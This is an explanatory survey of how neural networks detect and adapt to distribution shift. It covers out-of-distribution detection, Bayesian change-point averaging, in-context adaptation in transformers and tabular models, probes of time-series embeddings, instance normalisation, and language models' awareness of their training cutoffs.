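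### Ignoring variation and noticing it

Engineers usually want a network to ignore harmless changes in its input, and often train it on cropped or mirrored copies of images to encourage this. A cat classifier, for example, should give the same answer for a photograph and a cartoon. But the more similar its embeddings of photographs and cartoons are, the less useful they are for detecting a covariate shift from one to the other, and identical embeddings can't be used to detect it at all.

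Training for detection can also make predictions worse. *Outlier exposure* adds unfamiliar images to training and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection of new classes improved on most tests. But the network also learned to give low confidence to images it could otherwise have classified, and accuracy fell by over 10% on familiar classes whose images came from other sources or had blur, noise and similar damage.

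The conflict is between two uses of the same features, so a system can reduce it by using different features for each. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) takes features from an object detector before its layers specialize entirely in the training classes, because nothing in training makes later layers keep the information that distinguishes unknown objects. Another option is to use a separate network for detecting shift. With either approach, someone must still decide which changes should raise an alarm. A hospital may want its network to read scans from a new machine without raising one, or it may want a warning that the machine has changed.

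### Large-scale pretraining

A network pretrained on a broad range of images should learn many more features than a classifier trained on only a few classes. Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of image networks trained without class labels, and left its weights unchanged. They computed each image's Mahalanobis distance to a single mean taken over all familiar images. The table shows the AUC in percent. SSB-hard and NINCO contain images from classes outside the familiar ImageNet classes.

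| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |

A more complex detector gave nearly the same results with the largest network, which suggests that the features mattered more than the choice of score. Text models improved with size too. The AUC for detecting unfamiliar requests to a digital assistant rose from 85.6% with the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 90.3% with the largest.

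Li and colleagues also found that scale helps. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, a detector using the highest class probability accepted 77% of unfamiliar images as familiar with a standard network, ResNet-50, and 56% with the much larger DINOv2 ViT-G. Even with the larger network, the oracle's AUC was more than 5 points short of perfect. The best real detector did worse than the oracle, though choosing the most useful directions with knowledge of the unfamiliar data would have closed much of the gap between them.

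High scores can also reflect overlap between pretraining data and test data. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in performance among networks pretrained on that collection. Their pretraining data had included the test images, although the final classifier was not trained on them.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They collected 655 validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, which is an aquarium fish, but is labelled as an electric ray. They combined eight classifiers with 21 scores. The best combination, which used the largest DINOv3 network, still accepted 64.4% of these images. The classifier EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% of the images in NINCO. The new images are unusually difficult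 because human checkers had already passed them as members of the wrong class, so these rates don't describe unfamiliar images in general.

The same study tested models that embed images and text in a shared space. A detector built on such a model compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and a list of other names, and rejects the image if the other names match better. The best detector accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images when a language model supplied names of close relatives of each familiar class, but only 6% when it was given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The embeddings therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, unlike those of the network that confused dogs with cats, but the detector lacked a good list of names.

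### Examples of unfamiliar data

Collected outliers can supply some of that knowledge if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

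Lee and Kang measured how well such knowledge carries over to new outlier datasets. On ImageNet, their score without fitting to outliers had an AUC of 89.1%, and a linear detector fitted to several outlier datasets reached 91.7% on a new one. On CIFAR-100, fitting a detector in the same way lowered the AUC from 80.8% to 74.7%. The CIFAR-100 detector scored 94.5% on the outlier datasets used to fit it, so an engineer who tested it only on those would have thought it was a large improvement.

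Representative outliers can also be hard to get. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Engineers can record plenty of healthy machines, but faults are rare, and a new fault may not sound like any recorded before.

### Many inputs at once

Pooling inputs can make even a very weak score useful. Suppose the Mahalanobis scores of the dogs and the familiar images in the three-class experiment follow normal distributions with equal spread. An AUC of 53.7% then corresponds to a difference in means of 0.13 standard deviations. A difference this small is almost useless for judging one image, but with a batch of about 450 dogs and a very large reference sample, a test at 5% significance would detect the shift 80% of the time.

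The gain depends on the unfamiliar inputs arriving together and moving the average score in the same direction. If only a tenth of the images were dogs, the difference in means would be a tenth as large and the test would need about 45,000 images. An alarm would still not show which images were dogs.

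## How networks infer a hidden change from recent data

A network can adjust its predictions after a change without an alarm or retraining if its input includes recent labelled data. Researchers call this *in-context adaptation* because the recent data are in the context and the weights stay fixed. In the flip example, a single recent pair identifies the regime, but only because the labels contain no noise. With noisy data, a few surprising labels could be due to chance or the start of a new regime, and a good prediction has to allow for both.

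### Weighing every possible change point

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 100 times and gets 90 heads. The bias then changes without warning, and the next ten tosses give only 1 head. A standard estimate of the chance of heads, when the bias is unknown, is

(heads + ½) / (tosses + 1)

This estimate starts at ½ and approaches the observed share of heads. Counting all 110 tosses gives 91.5/111 = 0.82, while counting only the tosses since the change gives 1.5/11 = 0.14. The second estimate is much better, but computing it requires knowing when the change happened, and the predictor receives only the results of the tosses.

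The ideal predictor considers every possible change point. For each one, it makes the forecast that would be best if the change had happened there. It then averages these forecasts, using weights that depend on how well each change point explains the data:

weight of a change point ∝ (its prior probability) × (probability of all the tosses if the change happened there)

This is *Bayesian averaging*. If the prior probabilities match the process that produces the changes, no other predictor does better on average.

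In the example, the last ten tosses are strong evidence of a change. They favour a bias of 0.1 over a bias of 0.9 by

(0.1 · 0.9⁹) / (0.9 · 0.1⁹) = 9⁸ ≈ 43 million to 1

The evidence is weaker if the predictor has to estimate both biases. To find the probability of a run of tosses, it multiplies the estimates for each toss, restarting the count at the change point. This favours a change after toss 100 over no change by about 700,000 to 1. Unless changes are extremely rare, the averaged forecast will therefore be close to 0.14.

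Even the ideal predictor needs a few tosses to adapt. Suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1 against a change after toss 100, and the next tosses are all tails. After one tail, the probability of a change is still below 5% and the forecast for heads is 0.86. After three tails, the probability is 69% and the forecast is 0.36. A predictor that reacted faster would also overreact to the ordinary tails that a coin with a bias of 0.9 produces, on average, once in ten tosses.

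### Why the predictor needs memory

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor without memory cannot in general match this ideal, whatever its size. Such a predictor's forecast for a toss may depend on the toss's number but not on the results of earlier tosses.

A coin whose bias is fixed at either 0.9 or 0.1 shows why a predictor needs memory. After many tosses, the ideal forecast is close to the coin's actual bias. A predictor without memory makes the same forecast at toss 1,000 in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. A larger network wouldn't fix this, because the toss number contains no information about the bias.

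The disadvantage of having no memory can be measured in *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability forecast for the actual result. If both coins are equally likely, the best forecast without memory is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit per toss. A predictor with memory soon approaches 0.47 bits per toss. The proof also covers predictors that use only a fixed number of recent tosses, although a longer window brings them closer to the ideal.

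Giving the network the date helps only if training covered that date or a recurring pattern that includes it, as with the marker *h* in the flip example. The theorem already allows for a known date, since the forecast can be different at every toss.

Even when the timing of a change is predictable, its effect may not be. If a coin gets a new random bias every 20 tosses, a network can use the toss number to restart its count at the right time, but it has to estimate each new bias from the tosses that follow.

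### Networks trained on changing coins

In theory, ordinary training should teach a network with memory to approximate the ideal predictor. Suppose a program repeatedly draws random change points and biases, generates a sequence of tosses, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its log loss. The expected loss is lowest when the network's forecasts equal the Bayesian average for the distribution that generated the sequences. Training can only achieve this if the network can represent that average and gradient descent finds the right weights, so Genewein and colleagues tested whether it does on sequences of 256 tosses.

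The study trained and tested recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers. Recurrent networks update a fixed-size list of numbers after each toss, and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store. The study tested both with and without an extra memory called a stack. Transformers can look back at every earlier toss.

The change points followed one of four patterns:

- **Halving:** there is a 50% chance of a change at the midpoint. If it occurs, each half has a 50% chance of a change at its own midpoint, and so on.
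- **Ageing:** a change becomes less likely the longer a regime has lasted.
- **Periodic:** changes come at fixed intervals.
- **Uniform:** the length of each regime is drawn at random from 1 to 256.

If a change can follow any toss, there are 2²⁵⁵ possible sets of change points. Efficient algorithms can still compute the exact Bayesian average for the halving and ageing patterns, so Genewein and colleagues could compare the networks with an ideal predictor. They measured *regret*, a predictor's total log loss minus that of one given the true bias before every toss.

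Over 10,000 test sequences, the best of ten training runs was nearly optimal for every kind of network, but the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on the halving pattern. On the ageing pattern, all ten runs of every kind of network almost exactly matched optimal performance. On the periodic pattern, the networks learned when the changes came and did about as well as an algorithm that receives the change points in advance.

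These results come from test sequences with the same pattern of changes as the training data. When tested on the uniform pattern, networks trained on the ageing pattern performed much like the exact algorithm for the ageing pattern, and worse than networks trained on the uniform pattern. Among networks trained on the halving pattern, those that came closest to the ideal on that pattern tended to do worse on the uniform one.

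Performance also declined when Genewein and colleagues tested longer sequences, of up to 4,096 tosses, though LSTMs performed best. In a 512-toss example with no change, an LSTM trained on the halving pattern lost the most accuracy around toss 128, the most likely change point in training. A transformer forecast poorly after toss 256, where its training sequences had ended.

A network therefore learns to adapt to particular kinds of change, so its training has to include changes like those it will meet later. The exact algorithms have a similar limitation, since they lose their guarantee of optimality when their prior is wrong. But an engineer can write down and inspect an algorithm's prior, while a network's prior is implicit in its weights.

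### How a transformer can do the calculation

Experiments with coins show that networks can learn to approximate Bayesian averaging, but they don't show how networks might compute it. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit construction for a transformer. In the paper's problem, each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the weights change once, at an unknown time. With a single input, this is the line y = ax plus noise, with a slope a that changes.

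A transformer's *attention heads* compute weighted averages of information from earlier positions in the context. The construction uses them in four steps:

1. One head averages x², xy and y² over the examples so far. The next layer multiplies the averages by the number of examples, which gives running totals.
2. For each candidate change point, a separate head looks up the totals at that point. Subtracting them from the current totals leaves the totals for the later examples.
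3. From these, the network computes the slope after each candidate change point, the resulting prediction, and how well that candidate explains the data.
4. The network turns the last of these into weights and averages the predictions.

For example, suppose every input is 1 or −1, and the first eight examples follow y = x and the next two follow y = −x. The total of xy rises to 8 and then falls to 6, while the total of x² rises steadily to 10. The slope over all the data is 6/10 = 0.6. The slope after the eighth example is (6 − 8)/(10 − 8) = −1, which is correct. (The full method also pulls each slope slightly towards zero, because its prior favours small slopes.)

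The third step of the published proof has a small gap. It scores each candidate change point only on the data after the change, but the terms for the earlier data don't cancel as claimed, because each candidate assigns different examples to the first regime. In the coin example, ignoring the earlier tosses would favour a change after toss 109 over one after toss 100 by about 54 to 1, because the later change leaves only one toss to explain. The gap is easy to fix, since the second step already retrieves the totals for the earlier data.

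The number of attention heads in the construction grows with the number of candidate change points. It uses one head if the network receives the exact date of the change, and about 11 heads if there are 11 candidate dates. If the network has no information about the date, the number of heads grows with the length of the context. The construction shows only that this many heads are sufficient, so fewer may work. Genewein and colleagues' transformers had eight heads per layer and came close to ideal predictions on coins whose bias could change after any of 255 tosses.

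Dudley and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples, each with a change after one of examples 10 to 20, and tested them on 5,000 sequences that changed after example 12. A model that received only the range of possible dates for the change closely tracked Bayesian averaging. A model that received no dates did about as well, because it had learned the range from its training data. The results were similar when each observation depended on the previous one.

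Just after the change, models without advance notice had errors almost ten times the baseline. The ideal predictor's error also spikes at this point, because the data so far contain no sign of the change. A model that received the date one step late recovered immediately, while the others needed several more examples. Models without the exact date also did worse before the change, because they had to allow for the chance that it had already happened.

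After a change, it is sometimes better to keep using old data than to discard it. In one experiment, the new weights were roughly the negative of the old ones, as in the flip example. A model given the date of the change in advance matched an ideal predictor that used the old examples to estimate the new weights.

In practice, people often know when a change is coming but not what effect it will have. Dudley and colleagues tested a pretrained forecasting network on infectious disease data from Thailand between 1980 and 2021, around changes in government policy. All versions of the network received an input indicating whether the policy was likely to raise or lower the numbers, but only some also received its date. Supplying the date reduced error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change that extended past it. The advantage faded once data from after the change became available.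 The network's context also included other episodes with their own policy dates, which gave it examples of what tends to happen around such a date.

The theory covers only a single change and linear relations. It proves that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, although the experiments suggest that training often does.

### Forgetting at a fixed rate

*Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) gives a proof about the training of a simplified one-layer attention model that predicts labels from inputs while the relation between them drifts a little at every step. The model multiplies the influence of each example by λ at every later step. With λ = 0.9, an example from ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as a new one.

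Qin and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited training sequences reaches the lowest possible loss for this model. The proof treats λ as fixed, so it does not show that training would find the best rate of forgetting. Approximate calculations and experiments suggest that the best λ is below 1 when the relation drifts, so the model should gradually forget. Networks with more layers did better, perhaps because different layers can forget at different rates.

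Forgetting at a fixed rate suits steady drift better than abrupt change. With λ = 0.9, the last ten tosses in the coin example get 65% of the total weight. If heads are spread evenly within each regime, the forecast is 0.65 · 0.1 + 0.35 · 0.9 = 0.38, compared with about 0.14 for Bayesian averaging. In a stable regime, the same rule uses at most about 19 tosses' worth of information, however many tosses there have been. Some practical versions of this model adjust the forgetting rate to each input, which could reduce the problem, but the proof doesn't cover them.

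### Tables whose rules change over time

Real datasets have many features, and nobody knows the true distribution of their changes. One solution is to train a network on a wide variety of artificial changes. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to TabPFN, the network that reads a table of labelled examples as context.

TabPFN was trained on about 31 million artificial tables. Each table came from a random network of causes and effects, in which some of the links changed strength over time. A second random network took the date as input and determined these changes, so several links could change together. TabPFN received the date of each row and learned to predict labels for later dates.

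This task is harder than the coin problem in one respect. The context contains no labels from the period to be predicted, so the network must extrapolate from earlier changes. In one artificial example, it received data from four periods and correctly moved the class boundary in the next three. An ordinary TabPFN mostly left the boundary where it was, even though it also received the dates. Such extrapolation can't predict a sudden reversal if nothing in the earlier data indicates one.

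Across 18 test datasets, the network's accuracy on later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Most of the gain came from the eight artificial datasets, where accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 66.5%. The gain was modest on the ten real datasets, which are the better guide to practical use. Accuracy there was 73.6%, compared with 71.2%, and AUC was almost the same, at 82.2% and 82.0%. The network's confidence matched its accuracy better on both kinds of data. *NOMADD* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, also reports real and artificial data separately, on the grounds that some of the artificial test data resemble the network's training data.

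Helli and colleagues also tested simply supplying the date. They measured the F1 score, which is low if a classifier either misses many cases or raises many false alarms. On the artificial data, adding the date raised ordinary TabPFN's score from 46.7% to 56.7%, while training on changing tables raised it to 69.7%. On real data, adding the date barely changed the score, from 66.8% to 66.1%, and training on changing tables gave 68.2%. A more elaborate way of encoding the date helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the training data.

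### Newer networks and recent examples

Later work makes the case for training on changes less clear. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested several tabular networks on nine data streams. Each network predicted one row at a time and then received that row's label. The context always held the latest 1,000 labelled rows. The table gives accuracy in percent.

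| Network | Trained on changing tables | Average of nine streams | Stream with abrupt rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | No | 80.5 | 91.9 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Yes | 83.8 | 94.7 |
| TabICL (version 2) | No | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| TabFM | No | 86.9 | 94.2 |

The first two networks have the same design and size, so the difference between them is good evidence that training on changes helps. But the two newer networks did better on average without that training. They can do this because old data drops out of the context. A thousand rows after an abrupt change, every example in the context comes from the new regime, and the network only has to learn from a table with one rule.

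The disadvantage is slow recovery. On a separate artificial stream, all the networks failed just after a change because their contexts still contained rows that followed the old rule. With a context of 50 rows, TabICL and TabFM needed about 60 new rows to regain 90% of their earlier accuracy. With a context of 1,000 rows, they needed about 600, although the larger context gave better predictions once the data had settled. This comparison used a single run on one stream. Drift-Resilient TabPFN did best on the stream with abrupt rule changes, where finding a change within the context should help most. It narrowly beat TabFM, which has about 60 times as many weights.

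Verma and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial changing sequences. In one of them, restricting each row to information from earlier rows raised accuracy on abrupt changes from 71.5% to 88.0%. This probably helped because it revealed the order of the rows, which shuffling individual examples would have hidden. But a small network trained on such sequences reached only 60.2% on a real stream of electricity prices, where repeating the last label gives 85.3%. Its training data apparently included too few sequences in which neighbouring labels are usually the same.

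Examples of changing data can also help when they are in the model's context. Barboza and colleagues added 10,000 artificial rows with changes to TabPFN's context for the same kind of electricity data, and accuracy rose by 5.5 points. Accuracy did not improve immediately when the real labels arrived late. Late labels hinder in-context adaptation in general, because a model cannot detect a change in P(y|x) alone without labels. On four of Verma and colleagues' streams, delaying the labels by 1,000 rows reduced TabFM's average accuracy from 86.9% to 75.9%.

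### Searching a labelled history

A context of recent rows may leave out older examples that are more relevant to the current input. In *Learning to Query History*, Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026) trained a network to search a large, growing archive of labelled examples and use a few of them to make each prediction. The archive can include examples from after training, so the network can adapt without changing its weights.

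Each archived example has a short list of numbers called a key. The network turns the current input into similar lists, called queries, and is more likely to retrieve examples whose keys match them. Training improves the search and the classifier together. In one test, only one example contained the answer, and the network learned to find that example among as many as 256. The time it took to start learning grew in proportion to the number of examples, because at first it could find the right one only by luck.

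In another test, the boundary between two classes rotated by 180 degrees. For each prediction, the network searched an archive of 128 past examples and retrieved 16. It trained only on the first half of the period, but lost less accuracy in the second half than a classifier without access to the archive. Without dates, the network struggled to retrieve useful examples.

Gammell and colleagues then trained on pre-2014 Amazon reviews of electronics. An ordinary classifier lost little accuracy on later reviews, possibly because the text model that prepared its inputs had been trained on more recent text. To create a substantial shift, they changed the rule for a positive review from more than three stars to more than one, so that reviews with two or three stars counted as negative before 2014 and positive from then on.

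Retrieving only the labels of four past reviews reduced the loss of accuracy after 2014, but retrieving the reviews along with their labels did not. When given the full reviews, the network may have learned to judge their wording by the old rule instead of relying on their labels.

In this case, the network adapted even though the rule never changed in its training data. Two features of the training probably made this possible. The search initially favoured reviews with similar text, and the training program hid the current review from the classifier 90% of the time. The classifier therefore had to rely on the labels of similar reviews, and after 2014 those labels increasingly followed the new rule.

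## What pretrained models encode about time and change

Networks can learn to infer hidden changes if their training data include them. Most large pretrained models learn only to predict the next values of a series or the next word of a text, without labels for the changes. Their embeddings may still contain information about time and change, which researchers usually look for with linear probes.

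### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's embeddings while the network's own weights stay fixed. For an embedding with numbers e₁, e₂ and so on, it computes

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. To test whether a model encodes a jump in the mean of a series, a researcher collects embeddings of series with and without a jump, fits the w's and b on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. The oracle that separated familiar from unfamiliar images, described earlier, was a linear probe.

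A successful probe shows that the information is in the embedding, but not that the model uses it. Suppose one number in a cat classifier's embedding is the brightness of the photo, and the final layer gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could read the brightness perfectly, even though that number has no effect on the prediction. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to alter that information in the embedding and see whether the output changes.

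A model's output can also leave out information that its embeddings contain. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on sparse events in data such as shop sales and taxi trips. In 29 of 30 model-dataset combinations, a linear probe on the embeddings ranked events better than the model's own forecast did. However, a decision-tree method trained directly on the recent history did about as well as the best probes on four of the five datasets, so much of this information was easy to get without a pretrained model.

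### Changes within a time series

Choi and colleagues used probes to test three pretrained time-series models: Chronos-2, MOMENT and TOTEM. They generated artificial windows of 128 values from an autoregressive process with a persistence of 0.6. Each window had either no change, a change in the mean halfway through, a change in the size of the noise halfway through, or a steady trend throughout, and the probe had to identify which.

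The baselines use the same kind of classifier, trained on simple statistics of each window. The basic set includes the mean, spread and quantiles. The extended set adds the slope, step-to-step differences and correlations between nearby values. The table gives the F1 score in percent, averaged over the four types, as the changes shrink to 25% and 12% of their full size. Random guessing would score about 25%.

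| Input to the classifier | Full size | 25% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 embeddings | 92.4 | 68.0 | 39.6 |
| MOMENT embeddings | 89.1 | 62.0 | 37.3 |
| TOTEM embeddings | 74.1 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Basic statistics | 95.9 | 50.1 | 32.3 |
| Extended statistics | 97.5 | 61.7 | 38.4 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that pretrained models capture weak changes that handcrafted statistics miss. This is true of Chronos-2, especially in longer windows. With 512 values and changes at 12% of full size, it scored 64.3%, compared with 50.3% for the extended statistics. But MOMENT did no better than the extended statistics, and both sets of handcrafted statistics beat all three models on large changes. Neither set compares the two halves of the window, as a standard test for a change in the mean would, so a purpose-built detector might do better.

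The scores fall smoothly as the changes shrink, and any detector would show much of this decline. At this persistence, each half of the window is equivalent to about 16 independent values, and the difference between the two halves' means has a standard error of about 0.027. Full-size jumps in the mean are between 0.2 and 0.6, or at least seven standard errors. At 12% of full size, the jumps are between 0.9 and 2.7 standard errors, while a standard test detects a change 80% of the time only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors.

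As the changes shrank, the probe on TOTEM classified many windows with a jump in the mean as unchanged, while the probes on the other two models could still detect changes in variance. TOTEM converts a series into tokens from a fixed list, which may round away small differences in level, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The embeddings also encode persistence on a continuous scale. When the true persistence ranged from 0.3 to 1.1, a linear regression on Chronos-2's embeddings recovered it with an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.06 for both MOMENT and the extended statistics, and 0.12 for TOTEM. The embeddings show no jump at 1, the unit root. Choi and colleagues see this as a gap between the classical definition of stationarity and the way models represent time, but a jump would be surprising, since a short record can't reliably separate high persistence from a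 random walk.

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, examined where in a network such information appears by training probes on each layer of MOMENT and an earlier version of Chronos. The probes tried to recover the parameters used to generate artificial series, such as the slope of a trend. They could recover level shifts and trends by about the second layer, and they recovered changes in variance more easily from deeper layers. Probes trained on series with one such feature did worse on series that combined two. Real data usually combine several, so results on clean artificial series probably overstate how well probes would work in practice.

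### Removing the level of each window

Many forecasting networks never receive the level of a series, because the software removes it first. The usual method is *reversible instance normalisation*, or RevIN, which *NoRIN* (2026) describes as nearly universal in modern forecasting models. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the input window.
2. Subtract m from every value and divide by s.
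3. Have the network make a forecast from the result.
4. Multiply the forecast by s and add m.

For example, the windows 10, 12, 14 and 100, 120, 140 both become −1, 0, 1. If the network continues this sequence with 2, the final forecasts are 16 and 160. A network trained only on small values can therefore forecast large ones, as long as the pattern is the same.

Reversible instance normalization (RevIN) can greatly reduce forecasting error. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) tested a transformer on later dates and on customers or sensors that were not in its training data. When the model forecast 24 steps of electricity use from the previous 168, its mean squared error was 23.6 with all data scaled by one mean and standard deviation from the training set, and 0.93 with RevIN. On road traffic, RevIN raised the error from 6.5 to 7.3.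 The traffic data differed little between training and test, so there was little shift to remove. RevIN's original design also includes a learned scale and offset, which made almost no difference.

But RevIN also removes information that would reveal some shifts. Suppose the traffic on a road doubles but keeps the same daily pattern. Windows from before and after the change are identical once normalised, so their embeddings are identical and no probe on those embeddings can distinguish them. A jump inside a window remains visible, because the values before and after it still differ. Engineers can also monitor m and s directly, since RevIN already computes them.

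Losing the level can also make forecasts worse. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal that can't rise above a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, the window 96, 98, 100 also becomes −1, 0, 1, and the network from the example above would forecast 102. The level is hidden context, like the month in the coat sales example.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to Berthelier and colleagues, RevIN's designers assumed that the difference in level between a window and the period after it is roughly constant, in which case little is lost. Berthelier and colleagues found that this assumption rarely holds in real datasets. Critics call the loss of useful information "over-stationarization" and have proposed several ways to restore that information. The Non-stationary Transformer (2022) normalises its input but feeds m and s back into its attention layers. Dish-TS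 learns separate levels and scales for the input and the forecast, and SAN normalises short slices of the window and predicts the mean and spread of future slices. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) makes normalisation partial, with a setting that runs from 0 (no normalisation) to 1 (ordinary RevIN).

Berthelier and colleagues argue that the earlier alternatives are incomplete, tied to one kind of model or hard to train. Their own variant worked on artificial data but not on real data. RevIN improved results a lot on electricity data but made them worse on traffic data, so it seems best to test it on each dataset.

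### The training cutoffs of language models

Language models are less accurate on events after their training data end. This would be less of a problem if they could report where their knowledge stops. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) put 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 to 35 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. They looked for dates after which a model's answers became clearly worse, and also asked each model for its cutoff. The table shows four examples.

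| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's answer | Measured drops in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Of the 23 models with a published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date when asked, and none gave a later one. The answer from gpt-oss-120b matches the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, a much older model, so it may come from training text about that model. The measured dates are also imperfect because some models refuse to answer questions about recent events even if their training data cover them. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% after the first drop.

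*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which individual facts they know. It uses US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. Each question about a figure offers four values, and each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess. The test excludes figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

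GPT-5 answered 76% of questions correctly but marked only 38% as known. This exaggerates the gap because the two figures cover different sets of questions. On the same questions, it marked about 45% as known. Some of its correct answers must also have been lucky guesses, but it could answer roughly two thirds of the questions without luck, so it still clearly understated its knowledge. Of the answers it marked as guesses, 75% were correct for the period covered by its training data, compared with 33% for later periods.

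Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell to chance on questions about dates after mid-2021, but it still responded that it knew the answers for dates up to early 2023. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the model's last drop in performance came at September 2023. A model can therefore have different cutoffs for different kinds of fact, probably because many more documents describe a major news event than a particular share price.

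Telling a model to pretend it is an earlier date doesn't remove its knowledge of later events. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of answers it labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Anyone who uses such a prompt to test a forecasting model on past events will count remembered outcomes as successful predictions.

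Developers' stated cutoffs are also an incomplete safeguard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and that the instructions a company adds to the context may contain newer facts. It recommends using the model's release date as a safer limit.

### Old text in new training data

A cutoff is hard to learn from training data partly because a web page collected in 2023 may date from 2010. Many pages carry no date, and a phrase such as "the current president" does little to show when they were written. Shuffling also removes the order in which the documents appeared. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work that found that web collections contain a lot of outdated material and that deduplication software misses many copies. If a training set has ten copies of an old version of an article and one copy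 of the latest version, the model will mostly learn the old one.

One method estimates a model's cutoff by finding the period whose documents the model predicts best. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied it to OLMo2-1B, a small open model with training data up to December 2023. The method estimated a cutoff of October 2018, more than five years before the training data ended. Across 13 models, its estimates were wrong by an average of 2.7 years.

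### Two estimates of the current year

According to van Adrichem and colleagues, most earlier research on time in language models tested whether models reasoned correctly about dates or tried to update the models. In 2022, for example, researchers trained models on text labelled with its date. Later work steered models towards particular periods by altering their internal activity, and a 2025 study identified attention heads that help recall facts about a given time.

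van Adrichem and colleagues instead looked for a model's idea of the present, and measured it in two ways. One uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and after "In 2050 there", with "will". The implied current year is the first one for which the present or future tense is more likely than the past. The other measure comes from asking for the current year directly.

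Verb tense gave a good estimate of when a model's training data end, with an average error of about 10 months across 13 models that had only been pretrained. This probably works because a phrase such as "In 2019 there was" contains both a year and a verb tense that indicates whether that year had passed.

Asking pretrained OLMo2 models directly for the year worked badly, with average answers between 2011 and 2016. Older text may have pulled the answers back, since the most common years in the phrase "In [year]" in their training text were 2008 and 2010. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, the models' answer was 2023. The dates in those examples strongly influenced the answer. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 years to every date in the fine-tuning data, the model's answer was 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

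Putting the date in the context has a similarly uneven effect. A model can then state the year correctly but may still write about recent events as if they were in the future. One version of OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with the current year in its instructions, repeated whatever year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year correctly, and its tenses matched in 53% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. Gemma3-27B, which is the same size, stated the year correctly only 30% of the time.

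Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's embeddings that carries information about the year in the prompt. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the model's verb tense changed to match that year. This shows that the model uses the information to choose a tense, which a probe alone could not show. They found no similarly consistent mechanism behind the model's direct answers.

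Both measures estimate when the training data end, not today's date. To identify today's date, a model needs a date or recent news in its context.

### Facts that have changed since training

An outdated answer can look just like a correct one. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about a blood lead level that had become the EU limit for workers in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. The model based its answer on older, less protective US standards and did not warn that its information might be out of date.

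Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested whether a model's embeddings indicate that a fact is outdated when its answer does not. They asked six models who held certain positions, such as head of government or football coach, and who owned certain companies. They then trained a probe on the embeddings to identify facts that had changed since the model's training. On facts not used to train it, the probe had an AUC of 83% to 95%, depending on the model. Measures of the model's confidence had an average AUC between 49% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

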